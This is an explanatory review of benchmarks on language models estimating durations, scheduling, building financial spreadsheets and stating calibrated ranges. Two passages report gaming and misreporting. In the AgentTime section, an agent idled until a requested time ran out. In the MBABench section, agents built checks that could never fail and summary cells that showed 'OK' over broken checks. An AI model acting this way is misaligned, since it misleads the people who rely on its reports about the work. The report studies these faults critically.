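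Asking models which of two items needed more work did not improve accuracy. They chose correctly 56% to 63% of the time, while ranking the pair by the scores they had given each item separately was correct 59% to 74% of the time.

Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025), in *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, measured the size of estimation errors on 4,907 items from four open-source projects. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, before and after training it on each project's past items. The table gives the average error in story points. The older methods are three neural networks that also learned from each project's items.

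| Project | Standard deviation of scores | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Management | 16 | 17.05 | 4.25 | 4.30 |
| Mesos | 2.6 | 7.40 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Talend Data Quality | 7.4 | 7.13 | 5.13 | 4.22 |
| Usergrid | 1.2 | 11.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

This paper has no simple baseline either, but the standard deviations allow a rough one. Always guessing the median score gives an average error no larger than the standard deviation. The untrained model's average error was larger than that on three of the four projects, so a constant guess would probably have beaten it. On Data Management, the median score is 3 and the mean is 7.91, so always guessing 3 gives an average error of at least 4.9 points, and the trained model's error was smaller. The published statistics aren't enough to tell whether the trained model also beat a constant guess on the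 other three projects. The Talend and Usergrid tests seem to have used only 15 and 20 items.

Bui and colleagues designed their system for Planning Poker, a method in which team members estimate separately, discuss their differences and estimate again. Several agents can join the discussion in different roles, such as front-end and back-end developer. The accuracy test used a single agent, so it does not show whether discussion improves the estimates. In a separate trial with 12 participants, eight agreed that the agents helped them reach a consensus and four thought an agent could replace an expert. The trial used a different model, GPT-4o mini, and the paper does not report how accurate that model's estimates were.

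In both papers, the correct answer is the score developers assigned, not the hours the work took. A model can therefore do well by reproducing a team's optimism. A planner who wants realistic durations should give the model finished activities with their recorded times, from shortest to longest.

### How long the model itself takes

In other studies, models predict their own running time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) used 68 short tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds, such as writing code or summarising a text. The median estimate was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o, which often predicted minutes for work that took seconds. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were wrong by a factor of 5 to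 10.

Garikaparthi also asked which of two tasks would take longer, using 26 pairs chosen to be difficult. The four models got 46% to 58% right, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-5 was right on only 2 of the 11 pairs in which the harder-looking task was quicker. That could be chance, since at least one of four models guessing at random would do this badly 12% of the time.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tested newer agents on 222 tasks and compared each agent's forecast with a separate run of the same task without a time limit. The typical miss in the table counts overestimates and underestimates equally, so for a 15-minute task, forecasts of 30 minutes and 7.5 minutes are both off by a factor of 2.

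| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts too long | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8× |

Working for a requested time is a different skill. GPT-6 Astra came within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish its work and then slept until the time was up. A firm that asks an agent to check an estimate for an hour therefore cannot assume that it worked the whole time.

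These errors don't measure how well a model estimates a project's duration. A model's running time depends on the hardware, the length of its answer and the tools it calls, and the model has no internal clock. A project's duration depends on crew sizes, working hours, deliveries, approvals and fixed waits, such as the seven days the slab's concrete needs to cure.

Models give different estimates for their own time and a person's time when the prompt specifies which it wants. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko changed only whose time the prompt asked about. Fable 5 estimated about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol about three times longer. For rewriting a program called LuaJIT, Fable 5 estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours, or about two working years, for a person. The study did not measure how long people took, so these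 figures may be wrong. Someone who asks only "how long will this take?" may get the agent's own time. The prompt should say who will do the work and whether the answer should be in working days or calendar days.

### Fitting activities together

*R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) tests whether models can schedule activities when given their durations. One sample problem is to move two server racks between data centres. The table gives the minutes for each step and omits limits that don't affect the answer.

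| Step | Rack 1 | Rack 2 | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 27 | 26 | IT team |
| Unrack | 40 | 20, done by minute 52 | Forklift |
| Transport | 33 | 58 | Convoy |
| Install | 45 | 41, done by minute 300 | Forklift |
| Test | 32 | 34 | IT team, network engineers |

There is one forklift and one convoy, and the convoy is unavailable from minute 41 to 88 and from 169 to 203. Rack 2 must use the forklift first, because unracking rack 1 cannot end before minute 67. Both racks are then ready before the convoy returns at minute 88. The convoy has 81 minutes until its next blackout, but the two journeys together take 91, so one rack must wait until minute 203.

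If rack 1 travels first, rack 2 travels from minute 203 to 261, and its installation ends at minute 302, two minutes after its deadline. In the only valid plan, rack 2 travels first and the move ends at minute 313. Each rule is simple, but a choice made at minute 88 causes a missed deadline more than three hours later.

Jain and Wetter generated thousands of such problems in 200 levels of difficulty, with ten problems per level in each set. Each level added one dependency. One set contained only dependencies, and another added limited resources, blackouts, time windows and pairs of activities that cannot overlap. A third applied the same kinds of rules to data-centre moves. A solver confirmed that every problem had at least one valid schedule. The models got a single prompt and no tools, and a schedule counted only if it broke no rule, regardless of the schedule's length. The table shows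 the share of valid schedules, with harder levels weighted more heavily.

| Model | Dependencies only (five stages) | All rules | Data-centre moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 92% | 66% |
| o3 | 89% | 93% | 21% |
| Grok 4 | 98% | 18% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 29% | 28% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 26% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 3% | 1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 0% | 1% |
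| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Four models handled dependencies well, but only GPT-5 and o3 still did when the other rules also applied, and o3 failed on most of the data-centre moves. A good result on abstract problems is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will schedule a particular kind of project. For seven of the nine models, the most common fault was starting an activity before one it depended on had finished. GPT-5 and o3 rarely broke that rule when it was the only rule.

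Jain and Wetter also report the first level at which a model gets fewer than seven of ten schedules right. For GPT-5 on the data-centre moves, this is level 95. Chance strongly affects this measure. A model with a 90% success rate at every level would have a 92% chance of falling below seven at least once in 200 levels. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

### Letting a solver set the dates

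The alternative is for the model to write down the rules and for a solver to find the dates. A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. Jain and Wetter used one called CP-SAT to build their test. For the racks, the model would write lines such as these:

- start of install 2 ≥ start of transport 2 + 58
- start of install 2 + 41 ≤ 300
- transport 1 and transport 2 do not overlap

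A solver produces a schedule that obeys every rule it is given, however many there are, and it can report when no valid schedule exists. A language model working in text may produce dates even then. Jain and Wetter mention earlier work in which models wrote valid constraints for factory scheduling, but they left this approach for future research, so their results do not show how often a model would state the rules correctly.

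The main danger is an omitted rule. If the model leaves out the convoy's second blackout and sets the solver to find the earliest finish, the solver sends rack 1 first and gives an end time of minute 254. That order makes rack 2 miss its deadline. Leaving out the slab's steel delivery, as in the first section, would cause the same kind of error. A reviewer should compare the list of rules with the drawings, contracts and delivery dates before looking at the finished chart.

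### Comparing with a real project's schedule

The rack problems come from a generator, but Zhang and Yang (2025), in *CONSTRUCTA*, used a real schedule of 4,340 activities that experts had made for a semiconductor plant. They hid some of its entries and asked GPT-4o to fill them in. When the prompt contained randomly chosen rows of the schedule, the model got 8.4% of the start and finish dates right. Adding definitions and textbook passages raised this to 12.5%, and adding related activities, such as those just before and after, raised it to 25.9%. Also using a small model trained on the experts' preferences raised it to 37.3%.

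An answer counted as correct if either of the model's two best guesses was right. The model could probably infer many dates from the neighbouring activities, because an activity often starts soon after its predecessor ends. Even with this help, it got more than six in ten dates wrong, and the paper does not report by how many days. The company keeps the data private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

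The study also uses the experts' planned dates as the correct answers, and these may differ from the actual dates of the work. Neither this study nor Jain and Wetter's compares a model's schedule with the actual dates. A firm could do this by giving a model the documents that existed before a finished project began and checking its durations against the site records.

### Why average durations make a schedule too short

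Even with a valid schedule and unbiased durations, the finish date can be too early. Suppose two activities run in parallel, each is independently and equally likely to take 8 or 12 days, and the next activity needs both. Each takes 10 days on average, so a schedule that uses average durations shows both finished after 10 days. Both finish on day 8 in only one of the four equally likely combinations. In the other three, at least one takes 12 days, so the average finish is (8 + 12 + 12 + 12) ÷ 4 = 11 days. Planners call this the merge effect, and it grows with the number of parallel activities. For n such activities, the average finish is 12 − 4 × (1/2)^n days.

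| Parallel activities | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average finish, days | 10 | 11 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| Chance of finishing by day 10 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

The effect appears only where paths meet. If the same two activities ran one after the other, they would take 20 days on average, as the schedule shows. The effect also disappears if the durations always rise and fall together, for example because bad weather delays both activities.

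Float makes the effect smaller. In the slab schedule, excavation and formwork have three days of float. If together they are equally likely to take 4 or 8 days, and the steel delivery is equally likely to take 7 or 11, fixing can start on day 9.25 on average instead of day 9.

A solver that receives only average durations can set the finish date too early, as a person or a language model can. The planner needs a range for each activity and a simulation that draws from those ranges. The simulation helps only if the ranges contain the true durations as often as they should. Otherwise the finish date will still be too early, and so will every commitment that depends on it.

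### Deciding as the work proceeds

When durations are uncertain, planners can also choose the next activity each time one finishes. Many use a priority rule, such as multiplying each activity's latest allowable finish by the resources it needs and starting the one with the lowest result. An activity that must finish by day 15 and needs 20 units scores 300, so it starts before one that must finish by day 10 and needs 40 units, which scores 400.

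Tian, Mei and Zhang (2026), in *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge*, used a program to invent such rules. It starts with random formulas, simulates projects with each, keeps the formulas whose projects finish soonest and recombines them. The researchers then had DeepSeek V4 Flash choose the next activity in 15 simulated projects of 30 activities each, with ten runs per project. The table compares the model's results with each kind of help to its results without help, counting only statistically significant differences.

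| Help given to the model | Projects finished sooner | No clear difference | Finished later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told which measures matter most | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Shown only those measures | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Given the rule as advice | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Told to follow the rule | 13 | 2 | 0 |

Without a model, the rule matched or beat the average finish time of the model that followed it on 13 of the 15 projects. On the five projects with the strictest order of work, the two gave identical results, so the model added cost without improving the schedule. On the five with the loosest order, where more activities could go next, the model that received the rule as advice produced schedules that finished sooner on average than the rule alone on three. The program had evolved its rules on the same 15 projects with different random durations, so a rule may do worse on a new project.

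## Which errors remain when the model uses code and spreadsheets

Solvers and spreadsheet programs calculate exactly what the model enters, so a wrong input, a wrong formula or a misread brief still produces a wrong figure. Several tests from 2026, mostly on financial models, measure how often such errors remain.

### What the software corrects

Suppose an agent prices the first section's floor slab in a spreadsheet. It types in the inputs and formulas such as `=B2*C2` for the cost of the concrete, and the program calculates each result to about 15 significant digits. The agent then copies the total into its reply.

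Code and spreadsheets make only the calculation exact. The model can still refer to cell C2 instead of C3, or miscopy the total, as Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally did with long additions. The table shows how four formula mistakes affect the slab's total, which should be $18,480. None triggers an error message.

| Mistake in the workbook | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The contingency formula leaves out overhead and profit | $18,200 | −1.5% |
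| The sum leaves out the allowance row | $17,424 | −5.7% |
| The workbook adds overhead and profit twice | $22,176 | +20% |
| The steel line uses the price of concrete | $12,936 | −30% |

A model working in text may get one line in a hundred wrong, and anyone who recalculates that line will find the mistake. An agent using a spreadsheet usually writes one formula and copies it down the column, so the lines tend to be all right or all wrong in the same way. Recalculating them with the same formula repeats the mistake, so the reviewer has to read the formula, which is quick when a whole column shares it.

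### Building a financial model from scratch

The most detailed evidence comes from MBABench-2.0, a benchmark published in October in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026). It tests how well agents build financial models, which are workbooks that calculate a company's future revenue, costs, cash or value from a list of assumptions. Finance experts wrote its 101 original tasks, which include valuing companies, planning debt repayments and comparing budgets with results. Each task gives the agent a workbook with instructions, assumptions, data and questions, and the agent has to design all the calculations needed to answer the questions. Half of the tasks are rated Medium-Hard or Hard, and the longest would take a modeller with three years' experience an estimated 33 hours.

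The researchers tested more than 20 agents, built from eight models and four kinds of harness, and graded their workbooks on 129 criteria. One criterion, numerical accuracy, requires a correct formula-based answer to every question. The others cover what a colleague needs to check or reuse the workbook, such as stated units, formulas short enough to read and a single cell that sets the start date. As an example of the financial consequences of layout, Poeltl and colleagues cite Barclays' 2008 purchase of Lehman Brothers assets, in which an unclear spreadsheet led the bank to buy 179 more assets than it intended.

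To pass, a workbook must be numerically accurate. Of the other criteria, it may violate at most one of the 12 most important, two of the next 41, three of the next 52 and two of the last 24. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Many of the agents with weaker models or harnesses passed none.

On accuracy alone, the best agent got 59% of the tasks rated Medium or harder right and 45% of the Hard ones. Each agent tried each of the 20 Hard tasks once, so 45% is nine workbooks, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A task counts as right only if every answer in the workbook is right, so these percentages understate how often a single figure is right. One task asks 130 questions, and an agent with a 99.5% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would get all 130 right only 52% of the time.

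An AI judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol graded 109 of the criteria, and fixed rules graded the other 20, including accuracy. On 12 workbooks that experts also graded, the judge agreed with them 96.4% of the time. It missed 11% of the real violations, so Poeltl and colleagues regard the pass rates as upper bounds. They chose not to measure how often human modellers would pass, so the agents' 16% cannot be compared with a typical professional's pass rate.

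### Why the answers were wrong

Poeltl and colleagues examined every inaccurate attempt and found five main causes.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Pays a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Repays debt only from cash while an agreed credit line stands unused |
| Failed delivery | 15% | Leaves every answer blank, or delivers formulas that show errors |
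| Faulty building | 11% | Models 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No sense check | 2% | Lets the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which makes the market about 50 times too large |

Misreading and poor judgment caused a larger share of the inaccurate workbooks among stronger agents. Among the 12 agents running Claude and GPT models, they caused 85% of the inaccurate workbooks, while errors in building and delivery caused 13%. Among the eight agents running Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the shares were 52% and 47%.

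The share of misreadings rises whenever other errors become rarer, so shares alone could mislead. But Poeltl and colleagues also found that stronger agents did not make fewer misreadings or errors of judgment. For example, the weaker group might produce 100 inaccurate workbooks, 52 from misreading or poor judgment and 47 from building or delivery. If the stronger group made the same 52 errors over the same number of attempts, it would produce about 61 inaccurate workbooks, only eight of them from building or delivery.

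The remaining errors are also harder to find. A blank cell or an error code is obvious, but an agent that misreads an instruction writes a working formula that calculates something slightly different from what was asked. The reviewer has to compare the workbook with the brief to catch this, which is harder when the brief is ambiguous. Asking the agent to list how it interpreted each instruction lets the reviewer check those interpretations against the brief.

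### How a wrong figure can look reasonable

In the 130-question task, for example, the agent has to forecast a company's finances day by day for ten years and then value the company. None of the steps is difficult, but at each one the agent can take a shortcut that gives a plausible number.

One shortcut is to convert a cost of $100 a day to a monthly figure by dividing the yearly cost of $36,500 by 12. This is easier, but the correct figure depends on the number of days in the month.

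| Period | Correct cost | Yearly cost divided by 12 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $3,100 | $3,041.67 | −1.9% |
| February | $2,800 | $3,041.67 | +8.6% |
| March | $3,100 | $3,041.67 | −1.9% |
| Whole year | $36,500 | $36,500 | 0% |

A reviewer who checks the yearly total will find it correct, but the company's cash balance at the end of February will be about $183 too low for every $100 of daily cost.

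The valuation can go wrong in a similar way. An analyst values a company by converting its future cash into today's money at a yearly discount rate. Excel's NPV function does this, but it assumes that the first amount arrives one period after the valuation date. In this task, the function gives the value on 31 December 2026, but the question asks for the value on 20 July 2027, 201 days later.

Suppose the company is worth $80 million on the earlier date, the discount rate is 9% and, for simplicity, none of the forecast cash arrives before 20 July. The correct value is then 80 × 1.09^(201/365), or $83.9 million, so the workbook's $80 million is 4.6% too low. Changing the discount rate by half a percentage point can move a valuation by more than that, so nobody will notice the error from its size. If the company also owes $50 million, the shareholders' stake is worth $33.9 million, but the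 workbook shows $30 million, which is 11% too low.

Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly, but its workbook still failed, partly because it worked only for the ten years in the brief. In one harness, Kimi K3 replaced the daily forecast with a monthly one. When asked for the change in the money shareholders had paid in, which was $26.4 million, seven agents gave the balance, $933.6 million. Because they made the same error, comparing their answers would not have revealed it.

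### Checks that an agent builds from its own figures

Most agents add a sheet of checks to the workbook, with a single cell that shows whether all of them passed. Poeltl and colleagues found that these checks mainly compare parts of the workbook with each other.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always falls in that range, so the check can never fail. In another workbook, Astra tested a revenue forecast against a "benchmark" that was another forecast made from the same data.

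A check that multiplied each of the floor slab's quantities by its rate again and compared the sum with the total would have the same weakness. With a delivery-only price of $150 for concrete, the total is $14,520 and the check still passes. A useful check compares the total with a number from outside the workbook. The slab covers 200 square metres, so the wrong total comes to $72.60 per square metre and the right one to $92.40. If the firm's recent slabs cost between $85 and $100 per square metre, only the wrong total fails.

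Claude Fable 5.1 came closest to checking its results independently. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, it often compared results such as profit margins and bond prices with outside ranges and recorded who had judged them reasonable and when, though some of the ranges came from the model's own inputs.

The summary cell can also be wrong. In Grok 4.6's workbook for one task, the cell counted the checks that showed "FAIL" and displayed "OK" if there were none. A check with a broken formula showed an error code instead, so the cell did not count it. Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks, by several agents, in which the summary showed "OK" despite broken checks. In one by Claude Opus 5, the summary showed that every check had passed while the debt calculation contained errors. A reviewer can test the summary cell by breaking an input and seeing whether the cell changes.

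### Values pasted in place of formulas

An agent can also calculate a result in its own code and type the answer into the spreadsheet as a plain number. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the benchmark, reports an example from Anthropic's web-based Claude. Asked to simulate trading over more than 1,000 rows, the agent filled the output columns with correct numbers it had calculated elsewhere, so the workbook contained none of the trading rules. The Excel add-ins from Anthropic and OpenAI and ChatGPT Pro also tended to paste values, which were usually correct.

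Pasted values cause two problems even when they are correct. A reviewer can't see how the agent calculated them, so can't find a misread instruction by reading the formulas. They also stay the same when an input changes. Suppose the slab's concrete amount is a typed 7,500 and the supplier raises the price from $250 to $280. After the estimator updates the rate, the row shows 30 cubic metres, $280 and $7,500. The total stays at $18,480 when it should be $19,668, which is 6% too low. If the other rows contain formulas, the workbook updates after most changes, so the estimator has little reason to suspect that the total is wrong.

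A faulty formula can also give the right answer. In one task, Claude had to add up a company's results over the last four quarters, for each quarter in turn. Its formulas were off by one quarter, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the final answers did not change. Comparing those answers with the answer key would not have caught the error, but the study's judge, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it by reading the formulas. The same formulas would have given wrong answers if new quarterly figures had varied more.

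By October, pasted values seem to have become less common. Poeltl and colleagues write that agents usually deliver formulas that respond to their inputs, although some still typed values into the summary page. Part of the improvement may come from the instructions, since every agent in MBABench-2.0 received a page of rules like those a firm gives its staff. On the ten-year daily forecast, however, 11 of the 14 agents using commercial products built a timeline that a user would have to edit by hand to move or extend.

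A reviewer can test for pasted values in about a minute by changing one important input, such as a price or a start date, and checking that the total changes by the expected amount. Excel can also display formulas instead of results, which makes typed numbers easy to see.

### Harness and reasoning effort

Poeltl and colleagues ran the same models through the vendors' chat products, coding tools and Excel add-ins, and through a simple harness of their own. Numerical accuracy was much the same across the commercial products, but pass rates differed. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of the tasks in Codex (16 workbooks) and 7.9% in ChatGPT (eight). With one attempt per task, two equally good harnesses would differ by that much about one time in ten, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of a real difference.

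Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 answered about as accurately in Excel as in Cowork, but their Excel workbooks had fewer explanations and less complete navigation. A firm can therefore choose the most convenient product if it needs only the answer, but it should compare the products first if it will reuse the workbook.

The first MBABench found a larger effect, with commercial chat and coding products scoring well above the researchers' own harness when both used the same underlying model. By contrast, *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference in scores between three open-source harnesses on investment banking tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.9, 53.0 and 53.2 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5 and 56.7. Time per task varied much more, from 977 to 1,771 seconds for GPT-5.2.

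These results are compatible, probably because a harness matters most when it lacks something the task requires. The three open-source harnesses let the language model write and run code and work with files. The researchers' harness in MBABench-2.0 gave it a fixed set of 21 spreadsheet tools and stopped it after 40 steps, which is few for building a spreadsheet that needs thousands of linked cells.

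More reasoning helps a little. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored 86.9 out of 100 at low reasoning effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at maximum. These scores cover all the criteria, so part of the gain could come from tidier workbooks rather than fewer errors. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because an agent that returned the starting workbook unchanged would score about 50.

### Investment banking work

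In April 2026, the company Handshake AI published a benchmark by Lau and colleagues with 100 tasks of the kind that junior investment bankers do, such as valuing a company and presenting the result to a client. The tasks took a banker five hours each on average. Agents could search company filings and market data and had to deliver finished spreadsheets, slides or reports. Bankers wrote about 150 grading criteria per task, and an AI grader applied them.

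The best of nine models, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half of the criteria. Bankers who rated a set of the agents' work directly considered none of it ready to send to a senior colleague without changes. Lau and colleagues also set a passing score, above which bankers tended to say that a piece needed only light edits. GPT-5.4 reached that score on 16% of the tasks, and on 13% it did so in all three runs.

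The best pass rate on both MBABench-2.0 and BankerToolBench is 16%, but the match is a coincidence. A workbook fails MBABench-2.0 if it has one wrong answer, while work with some errors can pass BankerToolBench if its overall score is high enough. When Lau and colleagues required work to meet every criterion that bankers considered critical, GPT-5.4 passed 2% of the tasks.

The remaining errors resemble those in MBABench-2.0. In a forecast for two merging companies, the GPT-5.4 agent made an easily missed error by adding $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from expenses.

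| | Before savings | Savings taken off expenses | Savings added to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000m | $1,000m | $1,075m |
| Expenses | $800m | $725m | $800m |
| Profit | $200m | $275m | $275m |
| Profit as share of revenue | 20% | 27.5% | 25.6% |

The profit is correct either way, so a check on profit passes. The revenue is 7.5% too high, and so is any valuation that multiplies revenue by a fixed number.

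Pasted values were a serious problem for both Claude models from Anthropic's Opus line. Opus 4.6 produced work that looked promising, but most of the key values in its spreadsheets were typed numbers instead of formulas, which bankers consider unacceptable. Work that spans several files can also contain inconsistent figures. One presentation gave a company's yearly revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. A spreadsheet cannot prevent such mismatches once the agent copies figures from it into slides by hand.

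### GDPval and work across occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an older and broader benchmark from OpenAI, with more favourable results. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of them, experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. It was the strongest model on spreadsheets, slides and PDFs, while GPT-5 was the strongest on plain text.

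This is consistent with the low pass rates above, because GDPval's experts chose the better of two pieces of work, and a piece can win while containing errors if the other has more errors or is harder to read. The benchmark also contains few tasks of the kind discussed here. According to Yen and colleagues, five of its tasks involve financial spreadsheets, and construction is not among its nine sectors, so it provides little evidence about cost estimating.

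Its analysis of failures does agree with MBABench-2.0. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors, though every model sometimes invented data or miscalculated. Other experts then rated how serious GPT-5's losses were. They judged the work unfit for use in about 29% of the ratings, including about 3% in which they called it catastrophic, and preferred GPT-5's version after all in 23%.

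GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened its prompts to 42% of their original length by leaving out context, such as where to find the data. Experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often when the researchers told it to convert its files to images and inspect them before finishing. This check fixed many visible faults, but it can miss a wrong figure on a page that looks right.

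They also estimated how much time GPT-5 saves when an expert reviews its work and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. If M is the model's time, R the review time, H the expert's own time and w the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, the expected time is:

M + R + (1 − w) × H

On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's version, which took the model about 4.5 minutes to produce. GPT-5's work beat the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% of tasks, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves 11%. With the same times, a model would have to succeed on at least 28% of tasks to save any time.

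The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises work that isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it also leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes. A valuation dated 201 days too early could pass review, and the formula would then count the time saved even though the figure was wrong.

### Models released since

GDPval's ranking is long out of date. In June 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* ranked Claude Fable 5 first on GDPval-AA, a later ranking of 390 models on GDPval's tasks (Doroshenko, 2026). GDPval-AA compares models with one another, so it does not show how often they match a professional.

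For models of autumn 2026, the best evidence comes from company leaderboards. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on building financial models in Excel. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark for finance has longer assignments in fields such as banking and credit, and the company's GDP.xlsx consists of questions about existing workbooks. The percentages measure different things in each column, so they can only be compared within a column.

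| Model | Vals AI, building in Excel | Surge AI, GDP.xlsx | Surge AI, finance assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.7% | 23.1% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.9% | 30.3% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.7% | 29.1% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.2% | 38.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 18.3% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.0% | 20.3% | 8.8% |

These models have nearly the same Vals AI scores, from 20 October, but their Surge AI scores differ widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash is within five points of the leader at building in Excel but completes few of the longer finance assignments. Gemini 4 Argon leads on existing workbooks but trails the three Claude models on the finance assignments. A high rank on one spreadsheet benchmark does not mean a high rank on another, so a firm should test a model on the kind of work the model will do.

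Scores on the assignments have risen quickly, from 23.8% for Opus 5 to 42.5% for its successor, Opus 5.5, although the gain on the Vals AI benchmark was only 2.4 points. Snorkel AI's ranking for MBABench-2.0 does not yet show a similar jump. Its top three entries are still agents from the original study, led by GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

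## Measuring whether stated ranges are calibrated

A workbook with correct formulas produces a point estimate, but anyone budgeting from it needs to know how far the actual cost may differ. A model will give a 90% range on request. One job can't show whether the model's 90% ranges are calibrated, because calibrated ranges miss the actual cost one time in ten on average, and poorly calibrated ones often contain it. Testing calibration takes many ranges, the actual results and a way to score the ranges against them.

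### Coverage, sharpness and the interval score

Suppose a model gives ranges for N jobs at a confidence level of 1 − α, so that α is 0.1 for 90% ranges. Each range runs from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and the actual result is y. Coverage is the share of results that fall inside their ranges:

coverage = (number of jobs with l ≤ y ≤ u) / N

Sharpness is the narrowness of the ranges, usually measured by their average width, u − l. Neither number is enough alone, since very wide ranges reach full coverage and a model that repeats its point estimate as both limits has perfect sharpness. The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, combines the two, and lower scores are better:

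score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the range)

For a 90% range, 2/α is 20, so each dollar by which the range misses the actual cost adds as much to the score as twenty dollars of width. The table shows the scores of two 90% ranges for a job that ends up costing $1.3 million, with all amounts in millions.

| Range | Width | Distance missed | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
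| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 to 1.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

If the job had cost $1.0 million, the narrow range would have scored better, at 0.2 against 0.7. The score is therefore useful only as an average over many jobs. The penalty multiplier falls to 10 for an 80% range, which would give the narrow range a score of 2.2 at the job's actual cost, so scores for 80% and 90% ranges are not comparable. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasts, applies the 80% version to investment returns and calls the two faults it penalises "cowardice" and "recklessness".

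### Why honest ranges score best

Raising the upper limit by $1,000 always adds $1,000 to the score, but removes $20,000 of penalty if the cost turns out to be above the new limit. The change therefore lowers the expected score only while the chance of exceeding the limit is more than 5% (1,000 in 20,000). The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side, as a central 90% range should.

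For example, an estimator might believe that a job is equally likely to cost anything from $1 million to $2 million. The table gives the estimator's expected score for each of five ranges, again in millions.

| Range | Chance of holding the cost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to 2.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1.05 to 1.95 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 1.10 to 1.90 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 1.20 to 1.80 | 60% | 1.40 |
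| 1.25 to 1.75 | 50% | 1.75 |

The honest 90% range gets the best score. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The penalty in the table is also lopsided, since a range that leaves out half of the possible costs scores far worse than one that leaves out none.

A better-informed estimator can justify a narrower range and earn a better score. A poor score can therefore come from bad calibration or a lack of knowledge, and coverage helps distinguish them.

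### Jobs of very different size

In dollars, one bad miss on a $13 million job counts as much as a thousand equally bad misses on $13,000 jobs. The usual remedy is to take logarithms of both limits and of the result before scoring, so that the score depends on ratios. The two ranges above then score:

- 0.9 to 1.1: ln(1.1/0.9) + 20 × ln(1.3/1.1) = 0.20 + 3.34 = 3.54
- 0.7 to 1.4: ln(1.4/0.7) = 0.69

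A range of $9,000 to $11,000 for a job that costs $13,000 also scores 3.54. The logarithmic score remains proper, but it works only for quantities that are always above zero, which rules out a profit that might be a loss or a delay that might be zero.

### Ranges and yes-or-no confidence

A model can also state its confidence in a claim that is either right or wrong, such as "this job will cost less than $1.2 million". The standard measure for this is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts claims into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

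ECE = Σ (claims in group / all claims) × |accuracy − average confidence|

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points |

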